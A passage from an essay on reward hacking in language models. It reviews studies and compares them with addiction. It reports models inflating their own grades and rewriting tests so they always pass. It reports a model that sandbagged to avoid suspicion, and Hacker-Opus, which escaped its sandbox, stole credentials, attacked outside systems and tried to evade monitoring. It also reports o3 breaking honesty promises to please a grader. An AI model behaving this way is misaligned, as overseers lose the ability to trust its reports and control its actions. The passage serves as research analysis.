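When the model's grades of its own summaries set its reward, they exceeded the summaries' measured accuracy by about 0.92 on average. The gap was about 0.55 when the grades didn't set the reward, so only 0.37 of the 0.92 came from giving the model control of its reward. The rest was ordinary overconfidence, though the measure may exaggerate it. The researchers scored accuracy by how far a summary's wording overlapped with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. Inflation was much smaller, at about 0.20, for film reviews, where each answer is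 clearly right or wrong.

This is wireheading, but it is not good evidence of reward-seeking. Training reinforced giving high grades because high grades came with high reward, and it would have done so whether or not the models had any notion of reward. Inflating grades also didn't always replace doing the task, since Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while grading itself too generously.

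### Tampering when honest work doesn't pay

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, change the code that tested their answers to programming problems, but did not prompt the models to do so. A model earned 0.5 points if its program compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

Both models tried to rewrite the tests within the first ten training steps, but their own programs still failed most of the new tests. They then went back to trying to solve the problems but rarely succeeded, because the problems were of medium or high difficulty. After about 25 steps, the models returned to tampering and replaced the tests with commands that only printed a message, which always earned full marks. Wu and Tang saw the same sequence in five separate runs with each model.

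When the problems were easier, Phi kept solving them and never returned to tampering, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to learning at each step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to rewriting the tests. The rats that mostly chose sweet water over cocaine are a rough parallel, because in both cases use of the shortcut depended on what alternative was available and how much work that alternative took.

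Wu and Tang also compared the models' internal activity on pairs of everyday sentences, where only one sentence in each pair described an easy but illegitimate shortcut. They used the difference to measure how strongly a model was representing shortcuts. This measure separated tampering from other attempts almost perfectly, while similar measures for deception and for awareness of being tested tracked tampering less closely. If these measures are valid, the small models were taking a shortcut more than they were reasoning about an evaluator, so this is again tampering without clear reward-seeking.

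### Can reward hacking spread?

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that training a model on open reward hacking increased its misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training, as Højmark and colleagues describe the result. A method called inoculation prompting partly prevented this. It changes the training instructions so that the hack is closer to what they ask for, which gives the model less reason to learn that getting the reward means defying instructions.

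MacDiarmid also worked on a larger test at Anthropic, which Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained an early version of an Opus-class model, one of Anthropic's large Claude models, on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat. They consider the result, Hacker-Opus, a plausible stand-in for what ordinary training might produce if a company made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

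After learning to hack its rewards in training, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment in simulated cybersecurity tests, stole credentials and attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key. In one test, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered a similar attack and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target seemed real, then attacked it. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The version from before the hacking training never made unauthorised attacks in these tests.

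Hacker-Opus's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. This is much better evidence of reward-seeking than the experiments on small models. But the model seemed well behaved when a test had no clear grader, or no misaligned action that would earn a high reward. People's cravings for drugs can also depend on the setting.

Qi and colleagues found no sign that Hacker-Opus tried to preserve itself or to secure reward beyond the current task, unlike Ring and Orseau's agent, which guards its future supply of reward. This finding is less reassuring than it could be because, according to one of the researchers, normal alignment tests hardly reveal that anything is wrong with the model.

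### Do models act on what they think the grader wants?

Models sometimes reason in writing about their graders. In one example that Højmark and colleagues collected, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in deliberately worse work because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI, whose researchers took part in Højmark and colleagues' work, also lists an evaluation of GPT-5.6 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, among the cases of such reasoning.

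A model may think about its grader without saying so, or mention the grader and then act for some other reason. Højmark and colleagues therefore defined reward-seeking by how a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs change. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. If a model follows the grader, the two copies should behave differently. The researchers used training because a capable model might disbelieve claims placed in a prompt or recognise a test.

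They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during capability training, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
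|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Learning that honesty was rewarded changed its behaviour.

Like the rat experiments that make a reward worthless, this test can distinguish habit from goal-directed action. A model acting purely from habit should have behaved the same when its beliefs about the grader changed. The late version changed its behavior, so it was using those beliefs to choose what to do.

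To test whether the model simply does what any authority in the documents prefers, the researchers also compared authorities other than the grader, such as users and company leaders, on 14 coding tests. The model generally sided with the grader more as training progressed, although the strength of this trend varied between tests. Its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training on reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

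These results count against Turner's claim, read strongly as saying that training on reward will hardly ever produce a model that aims at reward. They don't show that the models value reward for its own sake, because the test can't distinguish between Carlsmith's two kinds of reward-seeker. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a public model gets. Simpler tests can also fail on a more capable model. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 in a prompt that users and the grader preferred different styles of code, it treated the contrast as a test and followed the users.

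Similar questions now arise outside planned experiments. After a brief investigation in August 2026, METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation was scored. In September, after its own models had been involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

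### Where the comparison with people holds

The most important difference between people and models may be that a person can choose never to try heroin, so its reward never changes their brain. A model in training makes many attempts at each task, and if one of them happens to find a hack, the algorithm strengthens that behaviour. The early version of Hacker-Opus made no unauthorised attacks, but it could not opt out of the training that changed it.

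Adaptation is harder to compare, because it depends on the training method. Wu and Tang's method compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average:

*learning signal = (score − group average) / spread of scores in the group*

Suppose a model makes four attempts, and one tampers and earns 3.5 points while the others earn 0.5 each. The average is 1.25, and the tampering attempt gets a normalized learning signal of about +1.7. Once all four tamper, the average is 3.5 and the signal is zero. A hack therefore behaves like an ordinary large reward that the learner comes to expect, unlike the drug in Redish's equation, which keeps producing a learning signal at every dose. But by the time the model's learning signal reaches zero, every attempt is tampering, and the scores provide no signal to reverse it.

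A model's reward also usually disappears after training. *Two notions of a goal*, a forum post, notes that a system with a training cut-off stops learning from reward once people start using it, whereas humans learn and act at the same time. A deployed model therefore gets no new reward to strengthen a bad habit, but it also can't unlearn the habit when the reward stops. A model that has learned to please graders may still act as if a grader were present. If it believes that nobody is grading, its training gives little indication of what it will do.

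| Feature | People and animals | Trained AI | Which way it cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration of the hack | Many people never try the drug | Training tries many actions and strengthens whatever scores well | Makes capture more likely in AI, if a hack is within reach |
| Foresight | People can refuse a reward that would change their values | A model might reason the same way, but it doesn't control what training strengthens | Both ways: foresight could prevent tampering, but also lead a model to resist correction |
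| Competing drives | Food, company or money can often outbid a drug | A training task may offer only one score, like a cage with one lever | More hacking where honest reward is scarce, less where the model can earn it |
| Adaptation | Pleasure often fades, though "wanting" may persist | With group comparison, learning stops once every attempt earns the same score | Against endless strengthening, but no help in undoing a hack |
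| Social restraint | Family, law and the sight of other people's ruin hold many people back | Developers add safety training and monitoring, which Hacker-Opus tried to evade | Against hacking where the restraint works, but a reward-seeker may behave well only when it expects a check |
| Intensity of optimisation | People pursue many aims, and often not very hard | Training adjusts the whole model towards its score, and o3 followed the grader more as training went on | Makes reward-seeking more likely in AI |
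| Reward absent after training | A drug goes on rewarding the person who takes it | A deployed model usually gets no reward but keeps what it learned | Both ways: nothing feeds the habit, and nothing corrects it |
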